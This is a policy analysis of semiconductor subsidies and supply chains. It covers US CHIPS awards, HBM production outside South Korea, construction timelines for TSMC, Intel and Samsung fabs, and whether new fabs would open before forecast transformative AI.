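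The sums also look small compared with earlier programmes. Multibeam and Thintronics, the two companies with the clearest packaging projects, could receive $190 million between them, while the packaging research that Commerce cancelled was worth $1.2 billion. TrendForce's *U.S. Plans to Invest US$874 Million* (2026) describes US policy as expanding beyond wafer fabs. That seems more accurate than calling it a pivot, because the large awards for logic chips are still in place.

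Commerce's other recent choices are even weaker evidence of a pivot to AI. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 it approved $765 million in grants for nine factory projects in rare earths, magnets, metal refining and power electronics. None of them makes or packages AI chips. From the research budget, it has proposed about $2 billion for quantum computing, more than twice the AI package. It has also awarded $900 million to three companies working on a light source for EUV machines, AI-designed materials and chips for harsh environments. The light source and the materials could eventually help AI chip production, but neither addresses packaging or HBM.

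### Did governments fund yesterday's bottleneck?

If AI demand had caused the change in priorities, policy decisions should have followed the shortages. Here are the main US decisions next to what was scarcest for AI chips at the time:

| Decision | Date | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
| Congress orders a packaging research programme | January 2021 | no AI chip shortage |
| President Biden signs the CHIPS Act | August 2022 | no AI chip shortage |
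| Preliminary terms for Intel, TSMC and Samsung logic fabs | March–April 2024 | packaging |
| Preliminary terms for Amkor | July 2024 | packaging |
| Final packaging research awards | January 2025 | packaging |
| Cancellation of Natcast | August 2025 | HBM |
| $874 million in letters of intent | July 2026 | HBM and logic |

US interest in packaging began before the AI boom, but AI probably influenced the 2024 awards. GAO describes the Amkor and SK Hynix facilities as packaging plants for AI, and Commerce chose them while AI companies were struggling to get enough CoWoS capacity.

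The changes since 2025 have simpler explanations than AI demand. By July 2025 Commerce had already committed 89% of its money for factory grants, leaving little for another round of large plants. The research budget became available again when Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of awards, and officials told GAO they were realigning it with the new administration's priorities. AI is one of those priorities, and Commerce's September 2025 call for proposals names it alongside quantum technology and biotechnology. But a government mainly trying to relieve shortages of AI hardware would presumably have spent more on high-bandwidth memory and packaging and less on magnets and quantum computers.

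Private investment followed AI demand more closely than subsidies did. TSMC's CoWoS lines have run at full capacity since 2024 and have orders into 2027, so the company has an obvious reason to build more. The timing was still imperfect. *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership* (Reiser, 2026) reports that Amkor's ten-year packaging deal with TSMC came during a memory shortage.

Commerce chose Amkor for funding during the packaging shortage, so the decision was timely, but Amkor's plant will not open until 2028, about three years after packaging stopped being the main constraint. GAO says a new chip plant takes two to five years to become operational, and packaging was the main bottleneck for only about two. A government that waits for a shortage before funding a plant will usually be too late to relieve it.

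By the same reasoning, the awards for logic chip fabs look better now than they did in 2024, when AI chip designers could still outbid other customers for wafers. The Commerce Department deserves only some of the credit, because it would have wanted those fabs even without an AI-related shortage. Its stated goal was to raise the US share of leading-edge logic production from zero to 20% by 2030.

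Amkor's plant could still be well timed. If new fabs ease the shortages of logic chips and HBM towards the end of the decade, AI chip designers will need more packaging capacity to use the extra parts.

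## Can subsidies create HBM production outside South Korea?

Subsidies can help move high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production out of South Korea, but so far they do so mainly through one company, Micron. It already makes about a fifth of the world's HBM without a Korean factory, using plants in Japan and Taiwan, and the American and Japanese governments are helping to pay for its expansion. SK Hynix is building a subsidised plant in Indiana, but that plant will still need DRAM wafers from Korea. Korean factories will probably help make at least 75% of the world's HBM in 2028 and at least 70% in 2030.

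### The stages of HBM production

"HBM plant" can mean several different kinds of factory, because a stack goes through four stages:

1. A fab makes wafers of DRAM dies with vertical wiring.
2. A fab, often a different one, makes the base die, which sits at the bottom and connects the stack to the AI chip's logic dies.
3. A packaging plant thins the DRAM wafers, cuts them into dies and bonds the dies on top of the base die.
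4. The packaging plant tests the finished stacks.

These stages can take place in different countries. SK Hynix announced in 2024 that TSMC would make its base dies for HBM4, the current generation. Micron plans to use TSMC starting with the next generation, HBM4E, while Samsung makes its own base dies in Korea. A stack made entirely outside Korea can therefore still depend on Taiwan.

These are the main projects outside Korea:

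| Project | Stages | Cost | Public money | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Indiana | stacking and testing | over $4 billion | up to $458 million in grants and $500 million in loans | second half of 2029 |
| Micron, Idaho | DRAM wafers, with HBM packaging later | part of a US programme of over $250 billion | shares up to $6.1 billion in grants with New York | mid-2027; second fab late 2028 |
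| Micron, New York | DRAM wafers | $100 billion for the whole complex | see Idaho | 2030 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM wafers for HBM | ¥1.5 trillion ($9.3 billion) | up to ¥500 billion | second half of 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | stacking and testing | about $7 billion | none announced | 2027 |

The American projects may also get the 35% federal tax credit.

### Indiana will stack Korean wafers

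SK Hynix broke ground on a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, on 27 August 2026. The company will make DRAM wafers in Korea and send them to Indiana, where it will stack, package and test them for American customers, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동*. In *SK Hynix breaks ground on US$4 billion Indiana plant*, Chen (2026) says the plant will package HBM rather than make it.

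The US government has been less careful about the difference. In December 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with SK hynix* promised that HBM manufacturing would be available in the United States. That is true of stacking and testing, but the plant would soon run out of chips to stack if wafers stopped arriving from Korea.

The schedule has slipped by a year. When Commerce made the award, it expected mass production in the second half of 2028, according to NIST's *SK hynix (Indiana)*. SK Hynix now plans to finish the cleanroom in October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029.

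The grant covers about 11% of the cost. The tax credit could be worth three times as much, around $1.4 billion, if the whole investment qualifies. SK Hynix broke ground four months before the deadline for claiming the credit.

SK Hynix's Indiana plant is due to start with HBM4E, which may no longer be the newest generation by then. The company has already sent HBM4E samples to customers, according to The Next Web's *SK Hynix breaks ground on a $4B memory packaging hub in Indiana* (2026). Micron's roadmap lists HBM4E for 2027 and HBM6 for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Sets 2027 DRAM and NAND Ramp Targets* (2026). The Indiana plant could still sell plenty of HBM4E because AI chips stay in production for years, but the newest HBM may well come from South Korea.

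권 puts the planned capacity at hundreds of thousands of DRAM wafers a year. Each DRAM die in a Rubin chip holds 24 gigabits. At the density SemiAnalysis found for SK Hynix's HBM, such a die takes up 150 square millimetres, so about 420 fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. That is enough for 35 of Rubin's twelve-die stacks if every die and every stack works. By this rough arithmetic, each 100,000 wafers would give at most 3.5 million stacks, about six months' supply for Nvidia's Rubin racks at the December 2026 shipping rate.

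The plant could be fairly large but may not add much to the world's HBM supply. The smallest-input rule applies to HBM too, so output is limited by whichever is scarcest of DRAM wafers, base dies and stacking capacity. If SK Hynix is short of wafers in 2029, a stacking plant in Indiana will only change where it stacks them. DRAM wafers currently seem to be the tighter limit. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says the industry needs new DRAM cleanrooms and cannot see when supply will catch up with demand, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

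### Micron's fabs in the United States

Micron is expanding DRAM wafer production, though not all of the wafers will become HBM. It originally expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in the second half of 2027. By December 2025 it had moved the date up to mid-2027 (MarketBeat, 2025), and that was still its target in October 2026. A second Idaho fab is due to produce wafers in late 2028.

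Micron plans to package HBM in the United States only after it completes the second Idaho fab, according to TrendForce's *Inside Micron’s $1 Trillion Market Cap Leap* (2026). Micron has not given a date, but 2029 looks like the earliest realistic one. Until then, any Idaho wafers meant for HBM will have to go to Micron's packaging plants in Asia.

Micron, which is to make wafers in Idaho, and SK Hynix, which is to stack HBM in Indiana, are competitors. Each designs its DRAM dies, base dies and bonding process to work together, so the Indiana plant could not simply switch to Micron's wafers if Korean supplies stopped. The two projects therefore would not combine into an American supply chain for HBM by 2029.

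A subsidy for a DRAM fab doesn't guarantee HBM either. Micron's fab in Manassas, Virginia, is increasing production of DDR4, an older type of memory, for cars, factories and weapons. In Idaho the company will have to choose between HBM and ordinary DRAM, and HBM has recently been less profitable. On Micron's September 2026 results call, Mehrotra said higher HBM prices had narrowed the gap in margins, but he didn't say they had closed it.

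Micron told analysts it wants its share of the HBM market to match its share of the DRAM market, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*. If it keeps to that target, some of the new capacity will make memory for phones, cars and ordinary servers even while AI companies are short of it. Each new generation of HBM also takes more wafers per gigabyte relative to ordinary DRAM, so Micron will need to add wafers just to keep its HBM output growing at the same rate.

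Micron eventually wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026). The spending plan behind this goal runs to 2035. The New York site will contribute little before then because its first wafers are not due until 2030.

### Hiroshima and Singapore

Japan's grant covers a larger share of its project than the American grants do, though the US tax credit could more than make up the difference. Micron broke ground on the Hiroshima expansion on 4 July 2026, and Japan's economy ministry will contribute up to ¥500 billion, a third of the cost. The Next Web's *Micron breaks ground on $9bn Hiroshima expansion to chase AI memory demand* (2026) puts Japan's share at about half. That figure counts all the support Japan has promised Micron, about ¥775 billion, which includes research money, so a third is the better figure for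 the plant itself.

Accounts of the timing also conflict. The Next Web expects shipments around summer 2028, but TrendForce's *Micron Breaks Ground on Hiroshima Fab Expansion* (2026) reports that Micron will not start installing equipment until the second half of that year. According to a sign at the site, the groundwork will end in February 2028. Evertiq puts the first output in the second half of 2028.

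Summer shipments therefore look unlikely, unless they come from equipment in existing buildings. The first wafers will spend months in the new fab before Micron can stack and test them. The expansion will probably add very little HBM before 2029.

Hiroshima has a large advantage over a completely new site because it already makes memory for HBM. Micron made its first HBM production wafer there, and the site is an important source of the DRAM process that Micron uses for HBM4. Helping an experienced factory grow, as Japan is doing, is much easier than starting a new memory company.

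Singapore will probably add capacity before the other projects. Micron broke ground on an HBM packaging plant there in early 2025, planning to open it in 2026 and expand its packaging capacity significantly from 2027. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) said the plant was on schedule, and the company confirmed the 2027 date in May 2026. Micron's announcement of the plant did not mention a subsidy, though that does not rule out tax breaks.

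Micron is also expanding in Taiwan, where it bought a fab in Tongluo from the chipmaker PSMC. It expects significant DRAM output there in the second half of 2027, soon after the first wafers from Idaho. The expansion adds supply outside South Korea but increases the industry's dependence on Taiwan.

### What favours Korea

Korea's biggest advantage is scale. The OECD's figure for Korean memory capacity, which includes flash, is equivalent to about 2 million standard 300 mm wafers a month, or 24 million a year. Even if "hundreds of thousands" of wafers a year meant 900,000, the Indiana plant would handle less than 4% as many. A large producer can spread the cost of developing a new process over more wafers, and can switch existing fabs from ordinary DRAM to HBM when demand changes.

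The gap may not close, because the Korean companies are expanding too. TrendForce estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to invest a combined 800 trillion won (roughly $580 billion). Samsung planned to have its newest Pyeongtaek fab fully running in November 2026 and to open parts of the next one in 2028 and 2030. SK Hynix expects its M15X fab to be fully running by 2027.

Korean companies also seem to build faster. SK Hynix plans to start building another fab, M17, in 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2029, which is at most two and a half years for a full DRAM fab. The Indiana plant will take about three years from groundbreaking to mass production, although it only stacks and tests chips, and Micron's New York fab will take about four. M17 could also be late. According to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, Mehrotra blames slow construction around the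 world on long lead times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and power supply. Grants do not directly solve any of these problems.

Experience matters a lot in stacking, because small losses add up. If each bond succeeds with probability y, and one bad bond ruins the stack, then:

share of good stacks = yⁿ

where n is the number of DRAM dies. With twelve dies, a 99% success rate gives 89% good stacks, while 98% gives only 78%. With sixteen dies the figures fall to 85% and 72%. A new plant that is just one percentage point worse at bonding would therefore waste more than a tenth of its output, including many good DRAM dies. Real plants can catch some faults early or repair them, so this is only a simplified model.

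Memory makers do not publish these success rates, so it is hard to say how far Korean companies are ahead of Micron, if at all. But SK Hynix has many more HBM stacks to learn from than Micron does. Its process engineers also work near the fabs that make the DRAM, which should help them trace a fault in a stack back to the wafer. Its engineers in Indiana will have to do this with the fabs across the Pacific.

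Korea's most visible advantage is its suppliers. 권 reports that about 100 suppliers of materials, parts and equipment are discussing a move to West Lafayette, Indiana, with SK Hynix. If most of them go, the plant there will have some of the support that Korean plants already have. But they have less reason to move for a single packaging plant than for a cluster of fabs.

### What favours Micron's sites

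Micron gets about 80% of the materials for its Hiroshima fab from within Japan, but America has fewer suppliers. Micron is putting $500 million into GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas, the only one in the country that makes blank 300 mm wafers, and has signed a ten-year supply deal (James, 2026, *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*). The Idaho fabs will also be next to Micron's main research centre, which should help it bring new products into production faster.

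Customers also want supply from outside Asia. Mehrotra says they value Micron's plans for American production and that its long-term contracts reflect this. By October 2026 Micron had signed 26 contracts under which customers must pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. Customers had committed $32 billion to back these contracts, mostly as cash deposits. That is about five times the federal grants for Micron's leading-edge fabs.

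With contracts like these, Micron probably doesn't need public money to expand now. Its operating cash flow was $44 billion in one quarter, and it plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders. The case for subsidies was stronger when Micron negotiated its grants, soon after the memory industry's last slump. Subsidies may also have changed where Micron builds, even if AI demand now determines how much it builds. Japan's offer to pay a third of the cost would be a good reason to choose Hiroshima over Taiwan.

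### How much HBM could avoid Korea?

Leaving aside equipment and materials, an HBM stack is made outside South Korea only if its DRAM dies, base die, stacking and testing all come from elsewhere. Apart from China's own HBM, almost all such stacks will come from Micron, because SK hynix's Indiana plant will use Korean wafers.

If three companies supply the whole HBM market, Micron currently has either 21% or 22% of it. Akimitsu gives the largest supplier's share as 57% and the market's concentration index as 4,174. The largest supplier is SK Hynix, so Micron and the third company have 43% between them. The squares of their two shares add up to 4,174 − 57² = 925, and the only shares that fit are 22% and 21%.

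In December 2025 Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow by about 40% a year, to about $100 billion in 2028. This fits Epoch AI's estimates, which imply a market of about $35 billion in 2025. The forecast may now be too low in dollars, because Micron has since agreed much higher HBM prices for 2027. Micron does not publish HBM capacity figures for Idaho, Hiroshima or Singapore, so nobody outside the company can compare its total planned output with demand.

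A share of 20% to 25% seems reasonable for 2028. Micron will have more packaging in Singapore and new wafers from Idaho and Taiwan, but Samsung and SK Hynix will also have added capacity. Micron could sell more HBM, as it can fill only half to two-thirds of its orders, but some of those orders may be inflated, as chip orders were during the pandemic shortage.

By 2030 the range is wider, perhaps 20% to 30%. Both Idaho fabs and the Hiroshima expansion should be running by then. To reach 30%, however, Micron would have to grow much faster than its competitors. If the market grew 40% a year from 2026 to 2030, Micron's HBM sales would have to grow by:

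1.4 × (30 ÷ 21)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 53% a year

That is possible if the Korean projects are late or Micron's next products are unusually good. But unless Micron's share of DRAM also rose, its share of HBM would then be the larger of the two, and Micron says it wants them to match.

No HBM will be made entirely in the United States in 2028, and probably no more than a few percent of the world's supply will be in 2030. Even if Micron reached its goal of making 40% of its DRAM in the United States, and the same proportion held for its HBM, American wafers would supply only about 8% of the world's HBM at Micron's current market share.

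Most HBM made outside South Korea will still depend on Taiwan for at least one stage of production. Micron packages HBM there, and its Taiwanese fabs were the first to supply DRAM made with its newest process, according to AllMind's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. HBM made from Hiroshima wafers and stacked in Singapore could avoid both South Korea and Taiwan, but from HBM4E onwards it would need base dies from TSMC.

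## Will subsidised factories open in time to matter for AI?

A logic fab ordered in the United States today would probably start volume production in 2030 or 2031. If the shortest forecasts are right and AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, that is too late to affect how companies develop the most important AI systems. Fabs already under construction have a better chance of opening in time. TSMC's second Arizona fab should start making 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027, and its third will probably follow in 2028 or 2029.

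### How long a fab takes

A company first needs permits, then puts up the building and installs a cleanroom. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* describes what happens next. Engineers check that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable before bringing in production tools. Some tools take only hours to install and tune, but lithography machines take much longer, and getting the first group of tools to work together takes months. Customers then have to check that their own designs work on the new line, a step called qualification. Meanwhile, the manufacturer adds tools and tries to raise the yield, the share of dies that work.

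TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach high volume, or three to five years in total. Three months later he gave a figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new manufacturing process, which a fab that copies an existing process can skip.

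*No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how long fabs take to build in different countries. Fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. The American average rose to 918 days for fabs built in the 2010s. Many fabs in the study were much simpler than today's, so a leading-edge plant probably takes longer than these averages.

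Permits don't seem to have delayed TSMC's recent Arizona fabs for long. The company started building the third within hours of getting its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC was still applying for permits for the fourth in January 2026, and that by April its executives said early work had begun. A company choosing a new site would probably wait longer for permits.

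Taiwan still looks faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. That figure may understate the full building time, because the company may have prepared the site before the announcement. But TSMC has land, suppliers and experienced staff next to its existing Tainan fabs, and it can convert 5 nm tools there to make 3 nm chips.

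### TSMC's record in Arizona

| Fab | Process | First production date announced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | 2024 | in volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 2 | 3 nm | 2026 | installing tools; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| 3 | 2 nm and A16 (1.6 nm class) | end of the decade | under construction; tools due from September 2027 |
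| 4 | 2 nm and A16 | none | site work began in 2026 |
| 5 | newer than A16 | none | broke ground on 4 December 2026 |

TSMC announced the first fab in May 2020, planning to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024 (TSMC 2020). The first tools arrived in December 2022 (TSMC 2022). US officials for a time expected volume production only by the first half of 2025, but it began in the fourth quarter of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement and about two years after the first tools arrived.

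The second fab's schedule has been less stable. In December 2022, when construction had just started, TSMC planned to begin 3 nm production in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, according to NIST. In January 2026 the company moved it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported, and in October it narrowed the target to the third quarter. If TSMC meets that target, production will begin about four years and nine months after construction started.

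TSMC completed the building in 2025, but Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that tools are due to arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC plans to begin volume production less than a year after that, in about half the time the first fab needed. This may be realistic, since Wei says TSMC has learned a lot in Arizona, but volumes in 2027 will probably be small.

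Chen expects the third fab to receive tools from September 2027. Wei's remarks, as quoted by SemiWiki, show that the 2026 date Focus Taiwan reported for the third fab's tools was for the second fab. If the third fab goes from receiving tools to volume production as quickly as TSMC plans for the second, it could reach volume production in mid-2028. If it takes as long as the first, it would do so in autumn 2029. TSMC itself promises only that the third fab will reach volume production by the end of the decade.

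The fifth fab has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It would open around 2030 if built at the first fab's pace, or in the second half of 2031 at the second's. The timing of later plants is even less clear. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), analysts twice asked Wei for a timetable. He said he had no firm dates and that the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand. The extra $100 billion is therefore best read as a plan that TSMC can slow down.

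TSMC also brings each new process to Arizona late. It starts new processes in Taiwan, close to its researchers, and has made 3 nm chips there in volume since late 2022. Production of 3 nm chips in Arizona will start almost five years later. The delay matters less for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chip designers often use a process that is a few years old, as Nvidia did for Rubin.

### Arizona's share of TSMC's output

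At 3 nm and below, Arizona's share is currently zero. If the 5 nm family, which includes 4 nm, also counts, the share is probably about 5%. TSMC's 2020 plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, or 60,000 a quarter. At an assumed $20,000 each, those would bring in $1.2 billion. TSMC's total revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion, and processes of 5 nm and below brought in 66% of its wafer revenue. Applying that percentage to total revenue gives:

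$1.2 billion ÷ (0.66 × $40.2 billion) ≈ 4.5%

The number of wafers is the weakest part of this estimate. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* puts the fab's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, which would give a share between 2% and 7%.

Much of this output is not for AI. According to GeekRadar, Apple says the fab will supply it with over 100 million chips in 2026. If the average Apple die measures between 50 and 100 square millimetres, those chips need roughly 75,000 to 155,000 wafers, or between a third and two-thirds of a year's output at 20,000 wafers a month.

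The second fab will matter more for AI. In 2022 TSMC expected the first two fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year between them, which leaves about 30,000 a month for the second. That is more likely to be a tenth of the world's 3 nm capacity than the quarter or so that PolicyRisk predicts. PolicyRisk's figure seems too high because Epoch AI's data imply that the world was already making nearly 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm at the end of 2025, and TSMC is also adding two 3 nm fabs in Tainan and one in Japan.

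Even so, one full Arizona fab, producing 360,000 wafers a year, could have supplied nearly all the logic wafers that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2025. They spent about $7 billion on logic wafers that year, which buys 350,000 at $20,000 each. But the fab won't be full until about 2028. If those designers' use of wafers doubles every year, they will need 2.8 million in 2028, and the fab could supply only about 13% of them.

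A reasonable guess is that Arizona will make about 15% of TSMC's wafers at 3 nm and below in 2030. This assumes that the second and third fabs each make 30,000 wafers a month and the fourth is half full, for a total of 75,000. It also assumes that TSMC makes 450,000 to 550,000 such wafers a month worldwide, which is very uncertain. Delays in Arizona could lower the share to 10%, and a quick start at the fifth fab could raise it to 20%.

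The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* gives a higher figure, about 30%, but this covers only 2 nm and newer processes and applies once TSMC has completed all the fabs it has announced. TSMC is unlikely to finish them by 2030, because construction of the fifth has only just begun.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel already has a leading-edge fab running in Arizona. In October 2025 it said that Fab 52, in Chandler, was making chips on its newest process, 18A. The first products were laptop and server processors, not AI chips, although AI data centres also need many server processors. Intel had TSMC make Gaudi 3, the AI chip it launched in 2024. Intel first planned to open its other big American project, in Ohio, in 2025, but in February 2025 it moved the start of production to 2030 or 2031.

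Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to start production in the second half of 2024, but later moved the date to 2026. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, said the fab would make Tesla's AI6 chip. Tesla intends that chip mainly for cars and robots, though Musk has also talked about using it in data centres.

Customer demand seems to explain these schedules better than construction does. Samsung and Intel slowed down when they had too few orders, while TSMC sped up because it had more than it could fill. A government can help pay for a factory building, but the company will usually wait for customers before installing the tools.

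Musk also plans to build his own fabs, in a project called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity and says it would have to operate any plant itself. Having TSMC run the plant might help an inexperienced owner avoid mistakes, but building the fab and installing its tools would still take years.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports unanimous agreement that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

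Sentinel, another forecasting group, now expects superhuman AI slightly later, in about 2028. Its previous forecast was 2031. That three-year change is about as long as it takes to build a fab, so a government that orders one can't be very confident about what AI will look like when the fab opens.

Some older forecasts are much slower. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. AI has progressed a great deal since then, so a median of 2047 now looks too late, but the survey still shows that experts have disagreed by decades. The three forecasts also measure different things, and AI could replace researchers some time before it can do every other job.

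### What a fab ordered today could contribute

Suppose a company orders a US fab in December 2026 that will eventually make 30,000 wafers a month. In the fast case, volume production starts after three years, the bottom of Wei's range. In the slow case, it starts after four and a half years, about as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab took from announcement. In both cases, output then rises steadily to full capacity over a year. The table shows how many wafers each fab would have made by the time transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The last column covers TSMC's second Arizona fab, assuming production starts in September 2027 and output rises at the same rate.

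| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Ordered today, fast case | Ordered today, Arizona pace | TSMC's second Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2030 | 180,000 | 0 | 1.0 million |
| 2035 | 2.0 million | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, no fab ordered today can affect how companies develop it. Even the second Arizona fab would contribute almost nothing. Its first wafers would need packaging, probably in Taiwan, because TSMC's own Arizona packaging lines are due only by 2029. The only way to get many more logic dies in time would be to switch existing fabs from other products to AI chips. Smartphones still accounted for 22% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and some of the wafers used for phone chips could go to AI chips instead. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would then limit how many of the extra dies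 could be used.

In the 2030 case, a fab ordered today would contribute little at best. TSMC's second fab would already have made about a million wafers, nearly three times as many as the four big designers used in 2025, and the third would have added more. In this case, the decisions governments and companies made between 2020 and 2025 matter much more than anything they do now.

If transformative AI arrives in 2035, new subsidies would have time to work. A fab ordered today would run at full capacity for at least three years before then, even at the Arizona pace, and a fab ordered in 2029 could contribute too. There would also be time to build the packaging and HBM plants that the extra logic needs. The argument for subsidising new fabs to influence AI development therefore depends heavily on forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who sees a 20% chance that it arrives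 after 2031 should expect a new fab to contribute beforehand in only about one case out of five.

### Why late fabs may still be useful

Chips will still be useful after transformative AI arrives. Once a developer has trained a model that can do research, having twice as many chips lets it run roughly twice as many copies. These automated researchers would also need compute for their experiments. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, demand for chips in 2031 could easily be higher than it would be otherwise.

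Chip buyers seem to expect AI's demand for chips to last beyond 2027. CNAS reports that customers had booked all of TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, and all of its fourth Arizona fab before construction began. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he doesn't rule out a dip before then. Some of these bookings may be inflated, and Wei says that what his customers tell him adds up to a total too high to be true. But companies that expected demand to end after 2027 would have little reason to reserve capacity so far ahead.

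Factories that open late could also matter in a long competition between countries. If no country gains a lasting lead from the first transformative systems, those with the most chips in the 2030s could run more AI for research, industry and defence, and a fab that opens in 2031 might be very valuable. It would be worth much less if the first country to build such systems quickly moved too far ahead for others to catch up.

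AI might also bring some of these dates forward by planning construction better, finding faults in tools sooner and raising yields faster. The first gains would probably be modest, because a new fab still needs equipment from a few suppliers, and ASML can't quickly double its output of EUV machines. Robots that could build fabs and their tools would ease this limit, but manufacturing the robots would also take time.

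A deliberate slowdown in AI development would give late fabs more time to open. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no such slowdown. If governments agreed to delay the most capable systems by four years, a fab ordered today could open before those systems arrived, and developers would have more compute when the delay ended.

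## Do subsidies and tariffs speed up or slow down AI compute?

A fab that opens in time adds to the world's AI compute only if the company would not have built the same capacity elsewhere. American subsidies seem to have changed where companies build more than how much they build. The US chip tariff of January 2026 has barely slowed AI, because it exempts nearly all the chips that AI companies now buy. A wider tariff would cost American data centres much more, but while chips are scarce, it would mostly change which countries get them.

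### Three effects of a subsidy

Additionality is the part of an investment that would not have happened without the policy, and it depends on whose capacity one counts. Suppose the US government helps TSMC pay for an Arizona fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month, and TSMC would otherwise have built the same fab in Taiwan. The subsidy adds 30,000 wafers a month to US capacity but does not change world capacity.

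A subsidy creates new capacity when it leads a company to build a fab it would not otherwise have built anywhere. A grant can do this by reducing what a cautious chipmaker stands to lose if demand collapses. This should matter most for companies short of money or customers, and much less for a company already building as fast as it can find tools, construction workers and power. In that case, extra money may just raise the prices of those things.

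Moving capacity can temporarily reduce compute. If the Arizona fab opened a year later than the Taiwanese one would have, the world would lose 360,000 wafers, about as many as the four big AI chip designers used in 2025. A one-year delay is plausible, since TSMC seems to build faster in Taiwan.

Each chip also costs more to make at a fab in an expensive country. The government can cover the difference, the manufacturer can accept a lower profit, or the buyer can pay more. Only a higher price for the buyer directly reduces how much compute an AI company can afford.

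### Public money next to private money

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion (Chen 2026, *TSMC's US$100 billion bet*). The US government's factory grants to all chipmakers total $31.2 billion over several years, about half of what TSMC plans to spend in 2026 alone.

The gap will probably widen. Analysts on average expect TSMC to invest about $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion, according to *台积电法说会* (张雅琦, 2026).

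AI companies spend far more still. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to put over $350 billion into AI data centres in 2025 alone, according to *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. This demand gives chipmakers a reason to build new fabs even without grants.

The federal tax credit is a larger incentive than the grants. TSMC's grant of up to $6.6 billion dates from when the company planned to invest $65 billion in Arizona. The credit was 25% until the end of 2025 and is now 35%, so it would be worth between $16 billion and $23 billion on $65 billion of qualifying investment.

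### How much building did policy cause?

The best-known estimate of the CHIPS Act's effect comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbied for the act. In 2024, the association and Boston Consulting Group forecast that the United States would get 28% of the world's chip investment from 2024 to 2032, compared with 9% without the act. If that is right, the act accounts for about two-thirds of the American total. But because the forecast compares shares of world investment, it mostly measures capacity moving to America and cannot show how many more chips the world will make.

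The U.S. Department of Commerce credits the January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan for the extra $100 billion that TSMC pledged to Arizona in July. The department doesn't estimate what TSMC would have done without the deal. TSMC's American customers wanted more chips sooner, which would have been a good reason to expand anyway. The deal's headline figure of $250 billion in Taiwanese investment also overstates its effect. According to RegFollower, that figure includes $100 billion that TSMC had already pledged in 2025, so at most $150 billion was new.

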